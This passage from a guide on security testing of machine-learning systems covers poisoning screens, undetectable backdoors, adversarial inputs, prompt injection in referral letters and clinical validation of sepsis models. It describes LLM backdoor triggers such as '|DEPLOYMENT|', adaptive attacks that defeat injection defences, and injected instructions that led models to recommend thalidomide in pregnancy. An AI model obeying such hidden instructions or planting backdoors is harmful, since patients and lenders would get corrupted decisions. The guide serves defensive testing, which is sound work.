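2. Subtract the average from each record's activations, and find the direction in which the remaining differences are greatest.
3. Score each record by how far it lies from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the records with the highest scores and retrain the model.

Activation clustering sorts the records under each label into two groups by similarity. If one group is small and clearly separate from the other, a reviewer inspects it.

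In this example, the attacker poisoned 5% of the images with that label. If only 250 in a million were poisoned, the largest differences would more likely come from something harmless, such as two makes of X-ray machine. Vassilev and colleagues confirm that screening works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data. They also cite research in which both methods failed on malware classifiers when the poisoned examples had correct labels. Many credit models are not neural networks, so testers have to look for outliers in the data itself.

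Screening can also do harm. Patients with rare diseases and members of small ethnic groups may have unusual records too, and deleting those records could make the model worse for those patients. The tester should check whose records the software proposes to remove before deleting any.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making assumptions about the attack. For example, hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to move, so a model may learn to associate the look of those images with serious illness, much as it would learn a planted mark. Someone who knows the hospital has to decide which associations make sense.

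### Retraining and planting test poison

If one source looks suspicious, the provider can retrain the model without it and compare the two versions, especially on the cases an attacker would care about. Removing any source changes a model a little, as does the randomness in training. The provider should therefore train each version several times, and also try removing a trustworthy source of similar size. If only the suspicious source makes a large difference, the provider should examine its records more closely.

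The provider can also test how much damage poisoning would do by deliberately poisoning a copy of the system. The copy must run on an isolated computer, and nobody should be able to confuse its data or model with the real ones. For a ward score, the testers might poison 50, 250 and 1,000 records in separate runs, and measure overall accuracy, sensitivity for each group, and how often the trigger works. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* tested several poisoning rates and found that harmful recommendations became more common as the share of poisoned samples rose.

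The planted records also test the defences. If the screening software misses all 250, its clean report on the real data means very little.

### Searching a finished model for triggers

A deployer that can't see the training data may still be able to search the model for a backdoor if the supplier provides enough access. For an image classifier, software can look for a small pattern that pushes almost any image towards the same answer. If a patch of a few pixels turns every X-ray into "no pneumonia", something is probably wrong. These methods generally assume a fixed pattern, so they can struggle with a trigger that moves around the image, changes with the input or depends on meaning, such as a pair of sunglasses in a photograph.

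Language models are harder to search because a trigger could be almost any text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds text similar to the trigger. In one model, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of those phrases set off the backdoor, so they would have given an auditor a good clue that it existed but not proof.

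A scanner from Microsoft found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). However, 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 20%, and attackers who know how the scanner works may learn to avoid it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, recommends combining several defences and says that finding and removing backdoors needs more research.

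### Limiting the damage by voting

Some defences guarantee that up to a certain number of poisoned records can't change a decision, even if nobody finds them. In Deep Partition Aggregation, for example, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and uses the models' most common prediction.

Suppose there are 1,000 models, and 620 vote to approve a loan while 380 vote to refuse it. Each poisoned record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Each vote that switches to refusal narrows the gap of 240 by two, so an attacker would need to switch 120 votes to force a tie. The approval can therefore withstand about 120 altered records. If altering a record could also move it into a different part, it could affect two models, and the limit would be about 60.

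The guarantee applies to one decision at a time. A vote of 510 to 490 could withstand only about 10 altered records, and to withstand 250, more than 750 models would have to give the same answer. The guarantee means only that this many altered records couldn't have changed the decision, which could still be wrong.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. If the Yale hospitals split their 362,926 stays into 1,000 parts, each part would contain only about 17 patients who deteriorated. With 50 parts, each would contain about 334, but even a unanimous vote could withstand only about 25 altered records. A developer who worries more about one corrupt source than about scattered poisoned records could put each clinic's records in a separate part. A corrupt clinic could then change only one vote, however many records it poisoned.

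### Backdoors that testing can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest company can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a loan model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that will make the model approve it. It then sells this service to applicants.

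The backdoor works like a digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The model behaves normally unless the application contains a valid signature, and only someone with the key can produce one. A tester who can only send applications to the model would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for two relatively simple types of model, even a tester who can see the whole model and its training data can't tell that it has a backdoor.

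The proofs assume that testers have limited computing power, that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe, and that the attacker trains the model. Someone who can only poison the data is in a weaker position, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that spectral methods would probably expose such an attempt. The tests above are therefore still worth running for a bank that trains its own model. But a bank that buys a model from a company it doesn't trust can't rule out a backdoor by testing.

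Some remedies don't depend on finding the backdoor. The company could provide a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed training procedure, including its choice of random numbers, but producing the proof takes much more computing than the training itself. The proof also doesn't help if the bank is paying for the company's expertise and has no training procedure of its own to check the work against. The bank could train the model a little further, though some backdoors survive that. It could also make small random changes to each application, which works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

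Controlling who trains the model is a more reliable protection. A bank with the necessary skills can train it on its own computers, with code it has reviewed and random numbers it has generated. If it has to buy a model, it can compare that model's decisions with those of a simple one built in-house, and ask underwriters to examine loans that only the purchased model would approve. Abtahi and colleagues propose that hospitals similarly compare models from different suppliers, although nobody has yet validated their version. The bank may never find the backdoor, but if an applicant uses it to get an undeserved loan, the bank's comparison could still flag the loan for review.

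## Testing against adversarial inputs

An attacker can make a trained model err by altering its input, without tampering with the training data. The altered input may look ordinary, like a scan with a little extra noise or a loan application with a slightly higher income. Testers measure resistance to such attacks by robust accuracy, the share of test cases the model gets right under the worst change the test allows. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives the formal condition. For an input x with correct answer y, let S(x) be the set of all allowed versions of x. The model f is robustly correct on x only if f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x), so the case counts as a failure if the model gets even one version wrong.

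Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 scans right, and testers find changes that make it fail on 300 of those 900. Its robust accuracy is at most 60%. It could be lower, because testers can't try every allowed change and may have missed some that would make the model fail on more scans.

### Which changes to allow

A test that allows too few changes to the input will miss real attacks, and one that allows too many will lower the model's score for changes that nobody could make.

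| Input | What an attacker might change | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Medical scan | Pixel values | The image still looks normal to a radiologist |
| Loan application | Fields the applicant fills in | Other fields stay fixed, and the record stays consistent |
| Road sign | Stickers, posters or light on the sign | The change has to work as the car approaches |
| Document for a language model | Any text the sender controls, including text people can't see | The document arrives by a route open to the attacker |

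*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) treats self-reported income as something a loan applicant can manipulate and date of birth as fixed. The values in an application must also be consistent with each other. For example, the loan amount, interest rate and term determine the monthly instalment, so a lender's software could reject an application in which the instalment doesn't match the other three.

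How testers enforce these rules can greatly change the result. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that predicts defaults on loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform. When they let the attack ignore the rules and discarded impossible records afterwards, an average of 3.7 attacks succeeded. When they kept the same limit on the size of the changes but made the attack follow the instalment formula and alter only fields within a borrower's control, the average was 2,832.3. The first method mostly measured how often an attack that ignores the rules happens to produce a valid record, and a lender that relied on it would have thought the model almost immune to attack.

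On a dataset of online payments, requiring valid values during the attack produced more usable attacks, while restricting the attacker to fields they control produced fewer. Testers therefore need an accurate list of the fields an attacker controls. The bank's fraud staff are probably the best people to write it, because they know which answers the bank checks.

### Running the test

The test has five steps:

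1. Fix the threat model and the budget. The budget covers the size of the change, the number of times the attacker can query the model, and the time and computing power available.
2. Add ordinary random noise of the same size, to see how much accuracy the model would lose by bad luck.
3. Run several standard automated attacks.
4. Adapt the attacks to this system and its defences.
5. Count a case as lost if any attack succeeded on it, and report the total.

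Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right on clean inputs, 885 with random noise, 700 under the standard attacks and 520 under an adapted one. If it gets only 480 cases right in every test, the report should give robust accuracy as at most 48%, even though no single attack reduced accuracy below 52%. Averaging accuracy across the attacks would be misleading because a real attacker will use whichever one works.

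An attack can also fail because the testers set it up badly. They can check for this by raising the attack's budget until it should succeed. If the model's accuracy still barely drops, the test is probably faulty.

In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) show why the choice of attack matters. They tested a model that outlines thyroid nodules. Its score measured how well its outline overlapped a radiologist's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect). The attacker could submit up to 500 altered images for each ultrasound clip and see the resulting outlines, but could not see inside the model. The model scored 0.76 on unaltered images. A generic attack lowered the score by only 0.01, so a hospital that ran only that attack would have passed the model. An attack that imitated the natural graininess of ultrasound lowered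 the score by 0.29, though the images still looked much the same.

The test used only 31 nodules, and the drop ranged from 0.04 to 0.78. The attacker could also compare each result with the radiologist's outline, which a real attacker might not have. Dietrich and McShannon describe this as a way to estimate the worst case.

### Why defences pass fixed tests and fail adapted ones

Dietrich and McShannon also tried three defences. The best one, which blurs fine detail before the model processes the image, recovered 0.10 of the lost 0.29. But they had designed the altered images to fool the undefended model. An attacker who knew about the blurring could look for changes that survive it.

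The same weakness affects many published defences for language models. Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, so they learn only whether it stops attacks written before it existed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence by repeatedly proposing an input, scoring the result and keeping what worked. More than 90% of the adapted attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Two defences that help a model keep track of the user's real request had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but let through over 95% of the adapted ones.

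Nasr and colleagues point out that the same thing had already happened in image research, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. They assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, which a hospital's own testers won't have. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) assumes a more modest attacker, who gets up to ten rounds of feedback from each defended system. A small team could do the same, as long as its report states the limit.

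In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested three types of credit model on Lending Club data, using four attacks that altered only fields applicants can change. Training a model on one attack made it much more resistant to that attack and close relatives, but helped little against a different kind. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection without making the model worse on ordinary applications. A lender that trains its model this way should leave at least one type of attack out of the training, so that the final test includes something new to the model.

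### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model reads instructions and information as the same stream of text. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* explains that in prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by supplying text that the model treats as an instruction. The injection is direct if it is in the user's message and indirect if it is in something else the model reads, such as a referral letter. *PhantomLint* (2025) compares hidden instructions to adversarial images because the document looks unchanged to a person but can affect the model very differently.

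PDFs are a particular risk because the text that software extracts can differ from the text on the page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that an attacker only has to put an instruction somewhere the system reads and the user doesn't look. Images can carry instructions too, according to *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*.

A hospital can test for this before launch. Suppose it wants a model to summarise referral letters. On an isolated copy of the system, testers could:

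1. take 100 old letters, with names removed, and record the model's normal summaries
2. add a harmless instruction to each letter, such as to include a certain code word, first in visible text and then in text that the page doesn't display
3. count how often the code word appears
4. repeat the test with an instruction that would matter clinically, such as to leave out an allergy
5. check whether the system warns staff when the extracted text differs from the visible page.

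The planted text has to be somewhere a real attacker could put it. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan planted text only in places that any malicious outsider could reasonably reach. A referral letter meets that standard, but the hospital's own treatment guidelines may not.

Testers should also record how much harm each successful attack would do. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a medical benchmark, rated model answers from 0 to 4 for severity. It found that the share of answers rated 2 or more could differ greatly from the share rated 3 or more. Defences that lowered the first share did not always lower the second, so the most dangerous answers could remain.

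*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations with three small commercial models. The models gave the unsafe recommendation being tested in 102 of the 108 conversations with injected instructions and in 4 of the 108 without them. The researchers also tried to make three larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient, and succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts.

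Those larger models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current models. The attack on them also relied on malicious code in the patient's browser that changed messages on their way to the model. An attacker with that much control could rewrite the model's reply instead. The study is good evidence that the models followed injected instructions, but weaker evidence that attackers would use this method. Testing with the hospital's own incoming documents would give a more useful figure.

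Results for indirect injection vary with the scoring method. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, counted 19.6% of attacks as successful when a language model scored them and 15.4% when simple rules did. A hospital should have clinicians check a sample of the scores.

### Altered road signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that specially printed signs could consistently fool one commercial car's sign-recognition system. Later researchers mostly tested attacks on academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four recent car models from best-selling brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. All three attacks use stickers to hide a sign from the car's camera. The researchers designed the stickers on publicly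 available AI models, because manufacturers keep theirs secret, then drove the cars past stop signs and 25 mph signs.

Researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. In 28 of them, the attack never worked. In the other two, it hid a stop sign from the same model of car every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for their attacks on unfamiliar AI models.

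Part of the explanation seems to be that three of the four car models keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, even if it disappears for a minute. A sticker therefore has to work every time the car might detect the sign. If the car has ten chances to detect the sign, and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working each time, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time (0.9^10). But memory makes a fake sign more dangerous, because the car has to detect it only once. A fake with just a 10% chance of working each time would succeed on 65% of approaches. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the real cars, so the low success rate they found is weak evidence about fake signs.

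Three attempts are also too few to rule out any single combination as a threat. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three attempts about 5% of the time. The 84 failures together are much better evidence that these attacks rarely carry over to commercial cars. However, all the tests took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, and the researchers did not adapt the stickers to each car. An attacker who bought the same model and practised on it might do better. A manufacturer can run that stronger test because it has full access to its own software.

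Researchers have done much less security testing of language models in transport, such as those that predict traffic or dispatch vehicles. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and found that only one included even a partial vulnerability assessment.

### Randomized smoothing

Attack tests can show that a model fails, but they can't prove that it will withstand the next attack. Randomized smoothing can provide that proof for small changes to an image. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image can shift the share of copies that get each answer by only a limited amount.

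Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the answer can't change if the total change to the image is smaller than

**R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))**

Here σ is the amount of noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

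R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of size 0.64 could alter one pixel by 163 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each.

With two possible answers, the proof goes as follows:

1. Of all the models that give answer A on 90% of noisy copies, find the one whose votes for A fall fastest as the image changes. It turns out to be a model that separates the two answers with a straight boundary, at right angles to the change.
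2. After a change of size d, that model gives answer A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ).
3. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(0.9), which is again 0.64. Every other model does at least as well.

The exact value of pA is unknown, so the system estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the 95% lower limit is about 0.88 and the radius drops to about 0.6.

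Noise also makes the model less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues used a smoothed model that was right on 67% of unaltered images, and could guarantee a correct answer on 49% for changes of up to 0.5. For changes of up to 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%. Assessors should ask for results at a stated radius instead of an average radius. The radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1, so a few very easy images can raise the average even when many others have no protection.

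The guarantee is narrow. A typical colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and brightening each by one level out of 255 is a change of 1.5, well outside the radius of 0.64. The model may still give the same answer, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. A large sticker on a road sign will usually be outside the radius too. The formula doesn't apply to rewritten documents, and form fields such as job type have no natural distance between values. Finally, the guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so it can also hold for a wrong diagnosis.

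### Open tools

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Dioptra are well-known free tools. The Toolbox, which began at IBM, is a Python library of attacks and defences for many types of model. Dioptra, from NIST, helps teams run tests, record the settings and repeat the tests on a new version of a model.

Other tools are more specialised. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks on image models, and RobustBench uses fixed rules to compare published models. *TabularBench* (2024) is a similar benchmark for models that use tabular data, and it limits what an attacker can change. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) provides simulated environments for testing AI agents. In its medical environment, direct injections generally succeeded more often than indirect ones.

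| Tool | Most useful for | What testers must add |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | A first round of attacks on most types of model | Realistic limits and adapted attacks |
| Dioptra | Keeping a record that an assessor can check and repeat | The threat model and the choice of attacks |
| AutoAttack, RobustBench | Image models | Changes specific to scans or road signs |
| *TabularBench*; FraudBench, from Zeng and colleagues | Credit and fraud models | The lender's own rules and list of changeable fields |
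| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | Agents based on language models | The organisation's own documents and software |

None of these tools includes information about what an attacker could realistically do at a particular hospital or bank, so it is not enough to report only that a model "passed" one of them. The report should also name the version, the attacks, the budget and any adaptation.

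### Would a real attacker bother?

Sceptics argue that criminals have easier options than adversarial inputs, such as forging a payslip, pulling down a stop sign or stealing a password. This is a strong objection to some of the research on medical images, because someone who can alter a scan inside a hospital's archive may also be able to alter the report. It is weaker for loan applications, where the applicant controls part of the input and gains from changing it. It hardly applies to language models, because writing a misleading sentence in a letter is a simple attack. Nasr and colleagues found that people were often better than automated methods at such attacks.

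The objection also depends on skilled attacks being expensive, and they are becoming less so. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards disabled and no defenders present. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the fastest run at about $50.

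That test involved computer networks, not scans or credit models. It doesn't show that criminals will switch to adversarial inputs, since easier hacking also makes passwords easier to steal. But a hospital or bank can no longer assume that few people have the skill to adapt an attack to its system. Its own testers can use the same kind of help, so a test that uses only a fixed list of attacks is harder to justify.

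Testers with a limited budget should start with the inputs that outsiders already control. For a lender, these are the application form fields and supporting documents. For a hospital, they are incoming letters and messages that a language model will read. Tests that alter the pixels in scans can come later, unless the system accepts images uploaded by the public.

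## Assessing a clinical model before a hospital uses it

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills many hospital patients, though early treatment saves some. A hospital that wants to buy a model to predict sepsis has to read the provider's evidence, repeat the tests on its own patients, choose an alert threshold that its nurses can cope with, and run the model silently before anyone acts on its predictions. Epic's sepsis model is the best example because researchers have tested two versions and got quite different results.

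### Reading the provider's evidence

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2018. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it, they got an AUROC of 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported. Much of the gap seems to come from how Epic dated the start of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor had already noticed the problem. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

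The first version's performance also varied between hospitals. In data that Patel and colleagues obtained for nine hospitals, its AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can train it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But by August 2025, only 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 still used the first. A hospital should therefore find out which version was tested and which one it would get.

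A hospital should also ask which patients the testers left out. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, that removed 30% of all sepsis cases. At a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases, the model caught only about 42% of all cases (0.60 × 0.70). The exclusion is reasonable, since an alert could hardly have come early enough to help those patients, but a hospital that applies the 60% figure to all its sepsis cases will overestimate how many the model catches.

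### What a regulator may have checked

Regulators have reviewed only some hospital software. In the United States, a company that sells software as a medical device usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most companies get it by showing that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, which doesn't always take a new clinical study. EU device law requires a clinical evaluation.

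Congress exempted some decision-support software from the US device rules in 2016. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. The first, set out in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that it must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must also work with medical information, make its recommendations to health professionals, and let them review the reasons for themselves so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. It may be hard for a model made of hundreds of small decision trees to meet the last condition.

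The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, and lawyers disagree about how much changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, see a broader reading of the exemption, which the FDA adopted without asking for public comment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift.

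It can be hard to tell whether a clinical model is regulated as a medical device, as sepsis alerts show. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA no longer considers the urgency of a decision, or the risk that staff will trust the software too readily, when it judges whether software merely supports a professional. Yet the CITI Program, which trains research staff, lists sepsis alerts among the FDA's examples of software that remains a device. A hospital should ask the supplier in writing whether its model is a cleared device and, if not, which exemption it relies on.

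FDA clearance does not prove that a model works on patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that 57% of FDA-approved AI devices lack clinical validation. Estimates depend on what researchers count as validation, but even lower estimates leave a large minority of devices without it. The hospital should read the FDA's public summary to find out how many patients the model was tested on and their age, sex and ethnicity. It should also check whether the company has recalled the product.

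### US rules on transparency and discrimination

Another set of US rules covers companies that make electronic health records. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that if these companies supply a predictive tool as part of a certified system, they must give customers details about it. These "model cards" cover how the developer built, trained and tested the tool. JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* says developers have had to comply since 31 December 2024. A tool that a hospital buys separately from another company may have no card.

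The cards may soon no longer be required. ASTP/ONC, which runs the certification programme, proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025, and comments closed on 27 February 2026, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office gave two reasons: the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful, and the White House wants to deregulate AI. The rule was still a proposal in August 2026, and Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advises developers to keep their disclosures in place until it is final.

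An assessor needs to know how the developer defined sepsis and from what point it measured time, so a model card can be useful even if few nurses benefit from it. Epic's first sepsis model shows what can happen when hospitals don't ask for this information. A hospital can protect itself by requiring the same disclosures in its contract.

As issued in 2024, a federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from these tools. Epic's second model, for example, uses age as an input. Hospitals should check the current text, since federal policy has been moving towards fewer duties.

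### Testing on the hospital's own records

Local validation means testing the model on the hospital's own data and patients. It starts with old records, because testing on them costs little and cannot harm patients. If the hospital has also trained the model locally, it needs to test it on records from a later period than the training data. Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in Massachusetts, trained the second version of Epic's model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and tested it on encounters from 2024.

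Someone has to decide what counts as sepsis, and there are several official definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to the same 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham. Of the three, researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, hospital quality reports use SEP-1, and public health agencies use the Adult Sepsis Event.

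| Definition | Cases | AUROC, all encounters | AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The choice of patients mattered even more than the definition. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and the model could easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Ranking patients ill enough to be admitted was much harder. A hospital that plans to use the alerts only on its wards should test the model only on ward patients, because including other patients would overstate the model's performance.

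The hospital also needs to know whether the model detects sepsis before its doctors do. Dutta and colleagues repeated the test using only scores from before staff ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, and accuracy barely changed. When they used only scores from before the first lactic acid test, another sign that staff suspect sepsis, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose, so the mix of patients had probably changed, which makes the fall hard to interpret. A hospital should still test the model both ways.

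Some models transfer well. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, which Duke Health developed, on 205,005 encounters at another health system's emergency departments and found AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960. But nobody could have known how well it would transfer before running the test, and sepsis models seem to do best in emergency departments.

### Calibration and the number of alerts

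Epic's model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, but the score is not a percentage. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and even at very high thresholds fewer than half of the flagged patients developed it. When Dutta and colleagues checked calibration for Sepsis-3, predicted and observed risk differed by about 5 percentage points on average, which is large when only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis. If doctors will read the score as a probability, the hospital should first convert it into one using its own data.

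For the same reason, a hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold. Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia to catch 60% of cases.

Suppose a ward admits 1,000 patients a year and the model performs as it did at Michigan, where 4.1% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The model's sensitivity there was 60%, and its false positive rate was 17%.

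| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| No alert | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

About 13% of the flagged patients have sepsis. If the false positive rate were 4%, as it was at MetroHealth in Ohio, the ward would flag 38 patients by mistake instead of 163.

The ward would have only one newly flagged patient every two days, but each patient can set off many alerts because the model recalculates scores every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeats for eight hours, but a patient who stays above the threshold for three days would still set off nine alerts. If flagged patients averaged three alerts each, the ward's nurses would answer about 560 alerts to find 25 cases, or about 23 per case. Wong and colleagues, who count every score above the threshold, report 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

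The nurses who will answer the alerts should see these figures before anyone fixes the threshold.

### Testing subgroups

Both studies of the second version compared its performance across groups, and neither found clear evidence that it works worse for any race or sex. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients.

That offers only limited reassurance. Sepsis was rarer among the Black patients (2.1% against 3.3%), and a group with more people who are plainly well is easier to rank. The AUROC also doesn't show whether the alerts would miss more Black patients than white ones. To find out, a hospital has to calculate each group's sensitivity at its chosen threshold, if it has enough cases. Even this very large study had only 36 Sepsis-3 cases among patients classed as multiracial or other.

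### The silent trial

A silent trial on live patients can expose faults that don't show up in old records, such as blood results that reach the model hours late. In Dutta and colleagues' silent trial, the system stored a score for every adult patient every 15 minutes for five and a half months, but clinicians saw none of the scores. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It would have flagged 21% of all encounters, or about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals.

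A silent run can reveal problems that a test on old data misses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service, where it caught more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold, so services that went live after the first test alone would have used the wrong one.

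Wong and colleagues could not do the same because their four health systems already relied on alerts from Epic's first version. They switched the alerts to the second version and studied it in use. Studying a model in use can make it look better than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, they can help a patient to be recorded as having sepsis, which makes the alert count as correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

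The trial has to run long enough to collect about 250 true cases, so that sensitivity can be estimated reasonably precisely. If 2.9% of encounters involve sepsis, the trial needs about 8,600 encounters, which Mass General Brigham sees in a little over a week. A small hospital with 20 encounters a day would need 14 months, unless it pooled its results with other hospitals.

During the trial, the hospital should freeze the model and the threshold, and have clinicians read a sample of records to check that the software labels sepsis correctly.

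### A limited start

A silent trial can't show what staff will do with an alert, so the hospital should start by using the model on one or two wards. It might decide in advance to stop if nurses answer more than ten alerts for each case found, or if more than a fifth of alerts get no response within 30 minutes.

It is harder to establish whether patients do better. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's model may have improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking for sepsis tend to record more mild cases. Suppose a hospital has 100 recorded cases and 20 deaths. If it starts to record 50 additional, milder cases, and all those patients survive, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% even if treatment has not improved.

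If a hospital group already plans to introduce the alerts ward by ward, it can choose the order at random and compare the wards that have the alerts with those that don't yet. This gives better evidence at little extra cost.

### What stronger evidence looks like

A randomised study can establish much more, as the Swedish mammography trial shows. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or AI-supported screening. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas.

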